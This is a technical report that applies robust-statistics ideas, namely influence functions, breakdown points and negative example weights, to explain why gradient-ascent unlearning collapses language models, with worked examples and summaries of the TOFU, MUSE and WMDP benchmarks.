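# Robust statistics and the collapse of gradient-ascent unlearning: influence, breakdown and example weights

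## Unlearning by gradient ascent, and how statisticians measure robustness

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. The examples to remove form the *forget set*, and the examples whose effect should stay form the *retain set*. There are several reasons to want unlearning for large language models, which learn to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Privacy law such as the European Union's GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased. Authors and publishers object to models that can reproduce their books. Developers worry about models that could help someone make a pathogen or attack a computer network. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) also list backdoors planted in the training data and false statements that a model makes up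 as targets for unlearning. They think unlearning suits the false statements badly, since there is no particular training example to remove.

Training a new model from scratch on the retain set alone removes the forget set's influence by construction. This new model is the *retrained reference*, and an unlearning method succeeds to the extent that the model it produces behaves like the reference. Retraining a large model for every request is too expensive, and saving up requests to retrain occasionally may not be allowed. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSE* that the GDPR sets a limit of 30 days, so a developer who receives two erasure requests 31 days apart must finish the first before the second arrives.

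The starting weights and the order of the examples in training are also random, so two retrained reference models will differ slightly. Unlearning is therefore called *exact* if it gives the same probability distribution over models as retraining would, and *approximate* if it gives a close one. Shankar and colleagues found no method in the families they reviewed that is equivalent to retraining.

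The retrained reference may still have learned about the forgotten text from other sources. A model trained on a fan encyclopaedia about Harry Potter, but not on the novels, still contains a good deal of information about Harry Potter. It predicts the novels worse than a model that memorised them, but not absurdly badly. Unlearning therefore aims for a particular level of error. Lee and colleagues count it as a failure both when the model still predicts the forgotten text too well (under-unlearning) and when it predicts the text so abnormally badly that an outsider can tell it was once in the training set (over-unlearning).

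### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Language models learn by reducing *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. For a question $q$ with an answer of $m$ tokens $a_1,\dots,a_m$, and model weights $w$, the loss is the average over the answer:

$$\ell(q,a;w) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_w(a_i \mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}).$$

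A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum. A token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, and one with probability one in a million adds 13.8. The amount grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Write $L(S,w)$ for the average loss over a set $S$. Ordinary training is gradient descent: compute the gradient of $L$, which is the direction in weight space along which the loss climbs fastest, and take a small step the other way. *Gradient ascent* keeps the procedure and changes the sign, so that the loss on the forget set $S_F$ rises:

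$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\nabla_w L(S_F,w),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is the same thing as minimising $-L(S_F,w)$ by descent. *Gradient difference* adds ordinary descent on the retain set $S_R$. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, write the combined loss as

$$L_{\text{diff}}(w) = -L(S_F,w) + L(S_R,w).$$

Both terms are averages, so if the forget set holds 40 examples and the retain set 3,960, each forget example has 99 times the weight of a retain example. Other versions multiply the forget term by an adjustable factor.

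Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, on the intuition that this should roughly undo the training that lowered it. Shankar and colleagues reject that picture. They read the evidence as showing that ascent starts a new path through weight space instead of retracing the original one, and that it leaves much of the model's internal representation of the material in place. The ascent objective also has no stopping point. The retrained reference model has a finite loss on the forget set, but ascent keeps pushing the loss higher after the model has passed that level.

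Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that under gradient ascent, general ability quickly fell to zero and the answers turned to gibberish. The quality of forgetting improved briefly, then dropped too. They called this *catastrophic collapse*, which this report shortens to *collapse*.

### Estimates, and the pull of a single data point

A small group of data points has made a fitted model useless. Statisticians have studied this kind of failure since the 1960s, mostly in much smaller models, under the name robust statistics.

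An estimate is a number, or a list of numbers, that someone computes from data. The mean of five measurements is one, and so, in a sense, are the billions of weights in a language model. Both belong to a family that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the *M-estimators*, which are estimates found by minimising a sum of per-example losses. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, describes Huber's article as the founding paper of a "stability theory of statistical procedures". (For a language model the description is an idealisation, since developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.)

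Take the simplest case, a single central value $T$ for the numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The M-estimator chooses $T$ to minimise $\sum_i \rho(x_i-T)$ for some loss function $\rho$. At the minimum the derivatives cancel, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi(x_i-T)=0,\qquad \psi=\rho'.$$

The function $\psi$ is the *score function*. It gives the pull that a data point exerts on the estimate when it lies at distance $r=x_i-T$, and the estimate comes to rest where the pulls balance. Four choices of $\psi$ cover most of what is needed later:

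- The mean has $\psi(r)=r$, so a point ten times as far away pulls ten times as hard.
- The median has $\psi(r)=\pm1$, according to the side on which the point lies.
- Huber's estimate has $\psi(r)=r$ up to a threshold $k$, and beyond it the pull stays at $k$ (or $-k$).
- Tukey's biweight, named after the statistician John Tukey, has $\psi(r)=r\,(1-r^2/c^2)^2$ for distances up to $c$, and exactly zero beyond.

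Suppose we have five numbers, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and we move the last one to 1,000. We set $k=3$ and $c=6$. In practice a statistician would scale both to the spread of the data, but fixed values make the arithmetic easier to follow. In the last two columns of the table, we move more of the numbers to 1,000.

| Estimate | Original numbers | 12 moved to 1,000 | 11 and 12 moved | 10, 11 and 12 moved |
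|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 207.6 | 405.4 | 603.4 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Huber, $k=3$ | 10 | 10.25 | 11 | 998 |
| Tukey biweight, $c=6$ | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 1,000 |

Moving one number shifts the mean to 207.6, far from all the data. The median does not change. Huber's estimate shifts by 0.25. The outlier pulls with force 3, the other four numbers pull back with a combined force of $4T-38$, and the two balance at $T=10.25$. Moving the outlier further, to a million, would not change this estimate. The biweight gives 9.5, the average of 8, 9, 10 and 11. Deleting the fifth number and recomputing gives exactly the same result, and corresponds to the retrained reference in unlearning.

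It often helps to view each estimate as a weighted average of the data, with weights $v(r_i)$, where $v(r)=\psi(r)/r$. For the mean, every weight is 1. In Huber's estimate, the number 1,000 has a weight of about 0.003, so its weight times its distance is still 3. In the biweight, its weight is zero.

### The influence function

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, turned this sort of comparison into a general tool. The *influence function* is the rate at which an estimate moves when one data point gets slightly more weight. Let $F$ be the distribution of the data, and let $\delta_z$ be a distribution that puts all its mass on the point $z$. Mix in a small share $\varepsilon$ of $\delta_z$, recompute the estimate $\hat\theta$, and divide the change by $\varepsilon$:

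$$\mathrm{IF}(z)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{\hat\theta\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\delta_z\big)-\hat\theta(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For an M-estimator with a smooth loss there is no need to recompute anything. Let $L$ now be the average loss over $F$. At the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$ the gradients balance, so $(1-\varepsilon)\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla\ell(z,\theta_\varepsilon)=0$. Differentiate this with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$, where $\nabla L$ vanishes, and what remains is $H\,\tfrac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)=0$. Hence

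$$\mathrm{IF}(z)=-H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, use the formula in this form.

The gradient gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the estimate. The inverse Hessian determines how far that pull moves the estimate, which is farther in directions where the average loss is flatter. In neural networks the loss is completely flat in many directions, so $H$ has no inverse. Singh and colleagues deal with this by adding a small constant to its diagonal. An example can also have a large gradient because of its inputs or internal features rather than its error, a property that statisticians call leverage.

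We can check the formula on the five numbers. For the mean, with loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$, the Hessian is 1 and the influence of a point is $x-\theta$. Add a sixth number, 1,000, to the original five. Its influence is 990 and its share of the data is one sixth, so the formula predicts a shift of 165, and the mean does go from 10 to 175. For Huber's estimate, the influence is 3, the predicted shift is 0.5 and the true shift is 0.6. These shifts differ because the influence function is a derivative, which is accurate for small changes in weight but only a rough guide for large ones.

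An estimator has *bounded influence* if no single data point, however extreme, can have more than a fixed influence. In this one-dimensional setting, the median, Huber's estimate and the biweight have bounded influence, but the mean does not. An estimator is *redescending* if the pull of a point also falls back towards zero as the point becomes extreme. The biweight is redescending, but Huber's estimate is not. Huber's weight $k/|r|$ does shrink towards zero, but only as fast as the distance grows, so the pull, which is weight times distance, stays constant. From here on, a *redescending weight* means one that falls fast enough for the pull to fall towards zero too.

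A drawback of a redescending $\psi$ is that its equation can have several solutions. In the example with one number at 1,000, $T=1{,}000$ also satisfies the biweight's equation. So does $T=500$, because every data point is more than 6 away and $\psi$ is therefore zero for all of them. A search that starts at 500 stays there, so users of these estimators start from a sensible value, such as the median.

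### The breakdown point

The influence function describes the effect of one point with a tiny weight. It doesn't measure how many bad points an estimate can withstand. The *breakdown point* measures this as the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, credit the idea to Hampel's 1968 dissertation and the simpler version for finite samples to David Donoho and Peter Huber, who published it in 1983. In that version, an adversary replaces $k$ of the $n$ points in a sample with any values. The breakdown point is $k/n$ for the smallest $k$ that lets the adversary move the estimate without limit.

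One bad point is enough to make the mean fail, so its breakdown point is $1/n$, which goes to zero as the sample grows. The median's breakdown point is about one half. In the table, the mean fails at the first replacement, while the other three estimates hold with two bad numbers out of five and fail with three. No estimator that shifts along with the data can have a breakdown point above about one half, because it cannot distinguish a majority of bad points from good data.

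*Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function* (Mathieu, 2021) restates the classical result connecting the two measures for central values: a bounded $\psi$ gives bounded influence and a breakdown point of one half, while an unbounded $\psi$ gives unbounded influence and a breakdown point of zero. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) showed that redescending estimators also reach one half if their loss $\rho$ keeps growing, however slowly. If $\rho$ levels off, as it does for the biweight, the breakdown point is typically slightly below one half.

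Davies and Gather stress that breakdown points are worth comparing only between estimators that respond to the data in the same basic way. An estimator that always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1, but it is useless because it ignores the data. Similarly, an unlearning method that barely changes the model avoids collapse but also fails to make the model forget.

Also, not everybody accepts bounded influence as the test of robustness. Mathieu contrasts Huber's view with that of Olivier Catoni, whose estimators have a $\psi$ that grows without limit, but only logarithmically, and who still proves good error guarantees for heavy-tailed data. With a scale of 3, Catoni's $\psi$ is about 33 for a point 990 away, compared with 990 for the mean and 3 for Huber's estimate. Such slow growth may be enough if extreme points are merely rare, but not if an adversary can put a point anywhere.

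### From five numbers to a language model

Influence functions already have their own branch of unlearning methods, which Shankar and colleagues review. Treating the forget set as the contaminated share of a sample, and asking for its breakdown point, is an inference from the textbook definitions, and the fit is imperfect. Unlike the bad points in a statistician's sample, the forget examples are known in advance, and there is nothing wrong with them as data. An outlier is also extreme from the start, whereas a forget example begins with a low loss, because the model has learned it, and becomes extreme only as the ascent succeeds. A weight that shrinks for extreme points would therefore leave the early steps of unlearning mostly unchanged and act on the late ones, where collapse happens.

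Testing such ideas on a real model requires a retrained reference that is practical to produce. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) supplies one. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 pairs in all. Because the authors are invented, a model can learn about them only from this data. The experimenter fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) on all 200 authors and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. The reference is the same base model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors. Starting from the base model rather than training from scratch probably makes little difference, since the facts occur nowhere else.

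TOFU reports two scores. The first, *forget quality*, is based on a truth ratio computed for each question about a forgotten author. This ratio is the average probability the model assigns to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the right one, with an adjustment for length. It is low for a model that has learned about the author. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the reference model. Forget quality is the test's p-value, so a high value means that the test does not detect a difference between the two models. For a model trained on all the data, with a tenth of the authors as the forget set, Maini and colleagues report a p-value of about $2\times10^{-19}$. Overshooting also lowers the score, because it makes the model worse than the reference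 and therefore different from it.

A p-value is an awkward measure, though, because it depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. With 2 authors and 40 questions, the p-value falls to 0.05 when the largest gap between the two distributions is about 0.30. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a gap of about 0.10 is enough. Equal forget quality on the small and large tasks therefore doesn't mean that the unlearned models are equally close to the reference.

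*Model utility* measures how well the model retains everything it should keep. It uses three sets of questions, about the retained invented authors, real authors and general facts. Each set is scored on the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's wording and the right answer, and a version of the truth ratio. The benchmark takes the harmonic mean of the nine scores, which is low if any one of them is close to zero, so a collapsed model scores badly even if one ability survives. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

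The TOFU benchmark is still in use, although it dates from January 2024 and its original experiments used Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, which are small models by current standards. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for language models, and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) selects its settings by the harmonic mean of TOFU's two scores after a series of forget requests.

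Two other benchmarks, MUSE and WMDP, recur in the evidence. MUSE, from Lee and colleagues, uses news articles and the Harry Potter books to test six properties: no verbatim recall, no recall of facts, no sign that the text was in the training set, preserved utility, tolerance of large unlearning requests, and tolerance of repeated ones. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced WMDP in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, with 4,157 questions by their count and 3,668 in the public release described in *Exploration Hacking* (2026). A method does well on WMDP if it lowers the model's score on these questions while preserving its scores on general tests.

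In TOFU's smallest task, the forget set is 40 of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, which is one per cent of the fine-tuning data and a tiny fraction of all the model's training data. If a language model under gradient ascent behaves like the mean, a few examples could be enough to ruin unrelated abilities. If it behaves more like the median, collapse needs another explanation. The questions are which one it resembles, and what weights on the forget examples would prevent the damage while still letting the model forget.

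## Forgetting as a negative weight: when the objective has a minimum

Ordinary training counts every example once, but an M-estimator does not have to. If example $i$ has weight $a_i$, the estimate minimises

$$\sum_i a_i\,\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$. Written this way, training, retraining and the ascent methods differ only in their weights.

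| Procedure | Weight of each retain example | Weight of each forget example |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 1 | 1 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 1 | $-\lambda$ |
| Plain gradient ascent | 0 | −1 |

Exact deletion gives an example a weight of zero, which removes it completely. Gradient difference gives it a negative weight, whose size $\lambda$ the developer chooses. The weights in Huber's estimate and the biweight lie between 0 and 1, so the classical results about these estimators do not automatically apply to negative weights.

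The sign of a weight matters because cross-entropy and squared loss are never negative. A sum of such losses with positive weights therefore cannot fall below zero. If some weights are negative, the sum may fall without limit, in which case the objective has no minimum.

### The deletion formula

Write $R(\theta)$ for the summed loss on the retain set and $F(\theta)$ for the summed loss on the forget set, and let $\theta(a)$ be the minimiser of $R+aF$. The original model is $\hat\theta=\theta(1)$ and the retrained reference is $\theta(0)$. At each minimiser the gradients balance:

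$$\nabla R(\theta(a))+a\,\nabla F(\theta(a))=0.$$

Differentiating at $a=1$, as for the influence function, gives $H\,\theta'(1)+g=0$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of the summed loss over all the data and $g=\nabla F(\hat\theta)$ is the forget gradient at the original model. Deletion changes $a$ by −1, so to first order

$$\theta(0)\approx\hat\theta+H^{-1}g.$$

This is the sum of the forget examples' influences, with the sign reversed. The plus sign makes it an ascent step on the forget loss. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) also describes influence-function unlearning as a single ascent step on the forget loss, rescaled by the inverse Hessian.

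*Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) starts from an exact identity. The retain and forget gradients cancel at the original model, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=-g$, while $\nabla R=0$ at the retrained reference. The retain gradient therefore changes by exactly $g$ between the two models. Approximating that change by the retain set's Hessian times the difference in parameters gives the deletion formula again, with this Hessian in place of the full one.

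For example, take eight retain numbers that average 0 and two forget numbers that both equal 10, with loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$. The original estimate is the mean of all ten, 2, and the retrained estimate is 0. The forget gradient at 2 is $2\times(2-10)=-16$. The first formula divides this by the full Hessian, 10, and gives $2-1.6=0.4$. The second divides it by the retain Hessian, 8, and gives $2-2=0$, which is exact because squared loss has constant curvature.

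The first formula misses a fifth of the required shift, and the forget set is a fifth of the data. For the mean, these two fractions are always equal. *When unlearning is free* (2025) adapts a more general result from earlier work. Under regularity conditions on the loss, the error is of the order of the forget share squared, while the shift is of the order of the forget share. The formula is therefore much more accurate when deleting one per cent of the data than when deleting twenty.

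### What plain ascent leaves out

Plain ascent takes a step $\eta g$ where the formula has $H^{-1}g$, so it uses a single number, the step size, in place of a whole matrix. Suppose the forget gradient is 1 in each of two directions, and the curvature is 100 in the first and 1 in the second. The correct step is then 0.01 in the first direction and 1 in the second. With $\eta=1$, ascent moves a hundred times too far in the first direction. With $\eta=0.01$, it moves the right distance in the first direction but only a hundredth of the right distance in the second. Taking more small steps eventually corrects the second direction, but by then ascent has moved much too far in the first.

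Ascent also recomputes the gradient at every step, whereas the formula evaluates it once. The example with ten numbers has only one direction, so a single step of the right size, $\eta=1/8$, takes the estimate from 2 to exactly 0, the retrained answer. But the forget gradient at 0 is −20, larger in magnitude than before, so the second step leads to −2.5 and the third to about −5.6. After ten steps the estimate is about −64.

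Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by holding the forget gradient at its starting value. They show that for squared loss their method is equivalent to maximising the forget loss with a penalty on distance from the original model, where the curvature of the loss sets the strength of the penalty in each direction. In the example this means minimising

$$-0.2\,(\theta-10)^2+(\theta-2)^2.$$

The minimum is at 0, which is the right answer, so an ascent objective can have its minimum in the right place if it includes the curvature term. Without that term, as Xie and colleagues note, maximising the squared loss has no finite solution.

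The curvature is hard to use in a real network, though. In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) computed the Hessian's eigenvalues for a small image classifier and estimated their distribution for Llama-2 on TOFU. The eigenvalues are the curvatures along certain perpendicular directions. Most were close to zero, and for Llama-2 some were negative. The formula divides by these numbers, so an eigenvalue of 0.0001 multiplies that part of the gradient by 10,000. Adding a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal raises every eigenvalue, but they found that if the constant is too small, the step is still much too long. They propose an algorithm that chooses the constant automatically.

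Block and colleagues describe a different failure. If a model fits every training example perfectly and the loss is at its minimum there, then $g=0$. They prove that every method built from loss gradients at that model leaves it unchanged, apart from any random noise the method adds. The theorem does not strictly apply to cross-entropy, whose gradient never reaches zero while the parameters are finite. But the gradient can still be tiny for a memorised example, and the deletion formula then divides one near-zero quantity by another.

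### Moving the weight below zero

With summed losses, gradient difference on the ten numbers minimises $R-\lambda F$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $8\theta-2\lambda(\theta-10)=0$, and hence

$$\theta=\frac{-20\lambda}{8-2\lambda}.$$

The denominator is also the curvature of the objective, so the solution is a minimum only while $\lambda<4$.

| Weight of each forget number | Curvature | Estimate |
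|---|---|---|
| 1 (original training) | 10 | 2 |
| 0 (retraining) | 8 | 0 |
| −1 | 6 | −3.3 |
| −2 | 4 | −10 |
| −3 | 2 | −30 |
| −4 | 0 | no minimum |

At a weight of −5, the equation has the solution $\theta=50$, but the curvature there is negative, so the point is a maximum and gradient descent would move away from it.

Every negative weight in the table gives an answer on the wrong side of 0. Unlearning brings the original model's answer closer to the retrained one only when $\lambda$ is below two thirds. For this estimate the best choice is $\lambda=0$, which leaves out the forget set and descends on the retain set alone.

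TOFU's version of gradient difference averages the loss over each set instead of summing it, and weights the two averages equally. With eight retain and two forget numbers, each forget number then counts four times as much as a retain number, which is the case $\lambda=4$. The two curvatures cancel, so the objective reduces to $10\theta$ plus a constant and falls at the same rate without limit as $\theta$ decreases. The set sizes don't affect this, because each average has curvature 1 however many numbers it covers.

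For a model with many parameters, the net curvature must be positive in every direction for the objective to have a unique minimum. For linear regression, Xie and colleagues prove that a unique minimum exists if the weight on the averaged retain loss is at least twice the ratio of the largest forget curvature to the smallest retain curvature. In the example, both curvatures are 1, so a retain weight of 2 satisfies their condition. The minimum is then at −10, which is five times as far from the retrained answer as the original model was at 2.

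A larger retain weight shrinks this bias, but Xie and colleagues show that even with the best weight their bound allows, gradient difference has the same error rate as ordinary regression on the available retain examples, which uses neither the original model nor the forget set. In their simulations, with 1,000 forget examples and 20,000 retain examples, of which the method could see between 10 and 30 per cent, the two estimates were almost indistinguishable when they tuned the weight by cross-validation, so tuning had in effect switched the forget term off. Their own method was more accurate than both, and they prove that no method with the same information can have a better rate.

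### Logistic loss

Squared loss grows faster and faster with distance, while cross-entropy eventually grows in a straight line. *Logistic regression*, which predicts one of two labels from a weighted sum of the inputs, is the simplest model with a cross-entropy loss. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, let $x$ be the vector of inputs, and call $m=y\,\theta\cdot x$ the *margin*, which is positive when the model predicts the right label. The loss is

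$$\log(1+e^{-m})=\max(-m,0)+\log(1+e^{-|m|}).$$

The last term always lies between 0 and $\log 2\approx0.69$, so over long distances only the first one matters. If the parameters move from zero in a direction $u$, the loss on example $i$ eventually grows at the rate

$$s_i(u)=\max(-y_i\,u\cdot x_i,\,0).$$

It grows if the movement makes the prediction worse, and otherwise it levels off. The objective of gradient difference is therefore bounded below exactly when

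$$\sum_{i\in R}s_i(u)\;\ge\;\lambda\sum_{j\in F}s_j(u)\qquad\text{for every direction }u.$$

The condition requires the retain losses to grow at least as fast as the weighted forget losses in every parameter direction. If any direction violates it, the objective falls to minus infinity along that direction. If the retain losses grow strictly faster in every direction, a minimum exists. In the borderline case, where the two rates are equal in some direction, the objective has a lower bound but may approach it only at infinity. The condition is inferred from the shape of the loss and parallels the textbook condition for ordinary logistic regression.

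A single forget example can violate this condition. Suppose the inputs are *linearly independent*, so that no example's input vector is a weighted sum of the others. Then some direction $u$ leaves every retain margin unchanged and lowers the forget example's margin at rate 1. For this $u$, the left side of the condition is 0 and the right side is $\lambda$, so the condition fails for every positive $\lambda$.

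The retain term limits forgetting only in directions that raise the loss on some retain example. Suppose there is one retain example with input $(1,0)$ and one forget example with input $(1,1)$, both with label 1. Decreasing the second parameter leaves the retain loss unchanged and raises the forget loss without limit. The loss on a new input such as $(0,1)$ rises as much as the forget loss, but monitoring the retain loss would not reveal this. If we add $(0,1)$ with label 1 to the retain set, its loss also grows along that direction, and the condition there becomes $\lambda\le1$.

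Linear independence requires at least as many parameters as examples. A language model has billions of parameters, and an unlearning run typically uses a few thousand retain examples. The model is not linear, but for small parameter changes the gradients of its outputs take the place of the inputs $x$, so there are very probably directions in which the parameters can move while leaving the outputs on the retain set nearly unchanged.

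*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), an analysis of unlearning losses for language models, states that plain ascent has no point where its gradient vanishes, but that the retain term gives gradient difference such a point. The claim about plain ascent is certainly right, and in the accompanying experiment plain ascent reduced model utility on TOFU to 0.000. The logistic case suggests that whether gradient difference has such a point depends on the retain data and on $\lambda$.

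A *ridge penalty*, $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, can also limit the ascent by penalizing large parameters. It grows with the square of the parameters' distance from zero, while the forget loss grows only linearly, so with logistic loss a minimum always exists. That minimum may be far from zero. For example, if a forget input has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the retain inputs, with $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=0.001$, the forget loss at the minimum is about 1,000, compared with 13.8 for a token with a predicted probability of one in a million.

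Outliers in ordinary logistic regression have the opposite effect, as Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*. They assume that the two labels overlap in the original data, so that no direction separates them and the estimate is finite. If they then add outliers with weight 1, the estimate stays within a bound that depends on the original data and the number of outliers, but not on where the outliers lie. This is because an example with a positive weight can only add to the left side of the condition above.

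Instead, the outliers shrink the estimate towards zero. With $k$ explanatory variables, $2k$ well-placed outliers are enough. For each variable, Croux and colleagues put two points with opposite labels at the same place, far out along its axis. If the variable's slope is large, the model gets one of the two points badly wrong, so the loss is lowest when the slopes are close to zero. They also tried a single outlier on a real dataset of 39 observations, in which the volume and rate of a breath predict whether blood vessels in the fingers constrict. As they moved a mislabelled point further away, both slopes went to zero and the share of correct classifications came close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

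So an added outlier can make a logistic model useless, but only by making its predictions stop depending on its inputs. The parameters can go to infinity only if an example has a negative weight, or if so many examples are removed that the classes no longer overlap.

### When the two sets resemble each other

Examples in the retain set that resemble the forget examples help keep the objective bounded, but they also create a different problem, which *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) analyses in detail.

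The simplest case is a forget set drawn at random from the training data. The retrained reference has never seen these examples, so for the reference they are like test examples. The probability that its accuracy on $n$ of them differs from its test accuracy by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2\exp(-2n\epsilon^2)$. For 1,000 examples and a gap of five percentage points, this bound is 1.3 per cent. A method that pushes accuracy on a random forget set well below test accuracy is therefore moving away from the reference.

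They then solve a form of logistic regression in which groups of examples share a feature. They use a ridge penalty $\mu$ and the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which is easier to solve than the logistic loss and close to it for examples the model fits well. If the feature always points to the right label, its parameter $w$ satisfies $w\,e^{w}=q/\mu$, where $q$ depends on the procedure. For training and retraining, $q$ is the share of the training examples that have the feature. For gradient difference, it is the share in the retain set minus the share in the forget set.

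Take 900 retain and 100 forget examples, with $\mu=0.001$. Suppose 100 retain examples and 5 forget examples have the feature.

| Procedure | $q$ | $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 105/1,000 = 0.105 | 3.42 |
| Retraining | 100/900 = 0.111 | 3.47 |
| Gradient difference | 0.111 − 0.05 = 0.061 | 3.01 |

Retraining raises the parameter slightly, since the feature is more common among the examples that remain. Gradient difference lowers it by almost ten times as much. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the two answers lie on opposite sides of the original model for a range of forget shares, here from 2 to 11 forget examples with the feature. Gradient difference gives $w=0.61$ with 11 such examples, but with 12 its objective has no minimum, although retraining would barely change the original model.

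The last result depends partly on the choice of loss. The exponential loss outgrows any ridge penalty as the margin becomes more negative, but the logistic loss does not, so a true logistic model with the same penalty would still have a minimum. The movement in the wrong direction comes from subtracting evidence that the retain set also contains, so it doesn't depend on which of these losses is used.

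The last example from Mavrothalassitis and colleagues shows that later training on the retain set may not repair the damage. They place 14 points at four locations and train a small nonlinear model to forget two of the four points at one location. Ascent on those two cancels descent on the two that should stay, so the objective has no term left for that location. The best decision boundary for this objective classifies 10 of the 12 retain points correctly, while retraining would find one that classifies 11 correctly. The worse boundary is a local minimum of the retain loss, so ordinary descent starting there does not reach the better one. As they acknowledge, the criticism does not apply to influence-function methods, which do not aim to make the forget set's loss high.

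### Early stopping and the missing target

One objection is that nobody runs gradient ascent to the objective's minimum. A developer takes a few dozen steps and stops, so what happens at infinity may not matter. In the example with ten numbers, one step of the right size gave exactly the retrained answer.

*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) gives this objection its best support. It studies two-label classifiers, both linear models and networks with one hidden layer, trained for a long time on inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Earlier theory shows that the parameters come to point in the direction of a weighted sum of contributions, one from each training example. An ascent step on an example subtracts a multiple of that example's contribution, and the right step size removes all of it. Melamed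 and colleagues prove that, after one such step, a linear model points in nearly the same direction as one retrained without that example. For the network, the result nearly satisfies conditions that any retrained model must also satisfy, which is a weaker guarantee because many different networks can satisfy them. In a synthetic setting, the step also preserved accuracy on new data.

Both assumptions matter. When inputs are nearly perpendicular, ascent on one example hardly affects the others, which rules out the dependence that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues describe. In their feature example, gradient difference starts at 3.42 and moves steadily down to 3.01, while the right answer is 3.47. Every step makes the model worse, so stopping early cannot improve on the starting model.

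The other assumption is that the developer knows the right step size. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call the general difficulty the *missing targets* problem. Ascent should raise the loss on a forget example only to the value it would have under the retrained reference, which the developer does not have. The target also differs between examples. In a blog post on the same work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues mention a sentence from Harry Potter about someone making telephone calls and shouting. It could come from almost any novel, so a model that had never seen the book might predict it about as well. The right increase in loss for that sentence is close to zero, while a sentence full of invented names should become much harder to predict.

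Georgiev and colleagues used SCRUB, a popular method that also raises the forget loss, to unlearn part of the image dataset CIFAR-10, and tracked individual images as it ran. Different images came close to their targets at different times, and many then overshot, so no single stopping time suited them all.

Georgiev and colleagues found the same pattern in a linear regression with 100 examples, 400 parameters and a ridge penalty, from which they deleted 5 examples. Descent on the retain set combined with ascent on the forget set first moved quickly towards the retrained answer, then diverged. Each forget input has a squared length of about 400, and about three quarters of it lies in directions that no retain input covers. If both losses are sums with equal weight, the ascent term contributes a curvature of roughly −300 in those directions, which the ridge penalty of 4 is too small to offset.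 In this convex problem, they used the size of the retain gradient to decide when to stop, with partial success, but they know of no obvious equivalent for neural networks.

Experiments on networks suggest that good stopping points exist for easy forget sets but are hard to find in advance. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues ran ascent, with and without descent on the retain set, on CIFAR-10 classifiers under many settings, and compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. For 10 random images, some runs of plain ascent seemed to forget without breaking the model. Identifying those runs requires comparing them with retrained models, which unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary, and the team calls the apparent success an illusion. For 100 images chosen because they strongly influenced the model's predictions, no run succeeded. Every run either left the model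 close to the original or ruined it. Another set of 100 influential images was easier, and some runs with retain descent worked, using about a quarter of the computation of retraining.

A fixed number of ascent steps can overshoot badly without causing collapse. In *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026), a study of models that predict properties of materials, 30 steps raised the forget loss to 3.08 times that of the retrained model and increased the test error by 8.3 per cent. The original model's forget loss was 0.93 times that of the retrained model, so by this measure leaving it unchanged would have come much closer to retraining.

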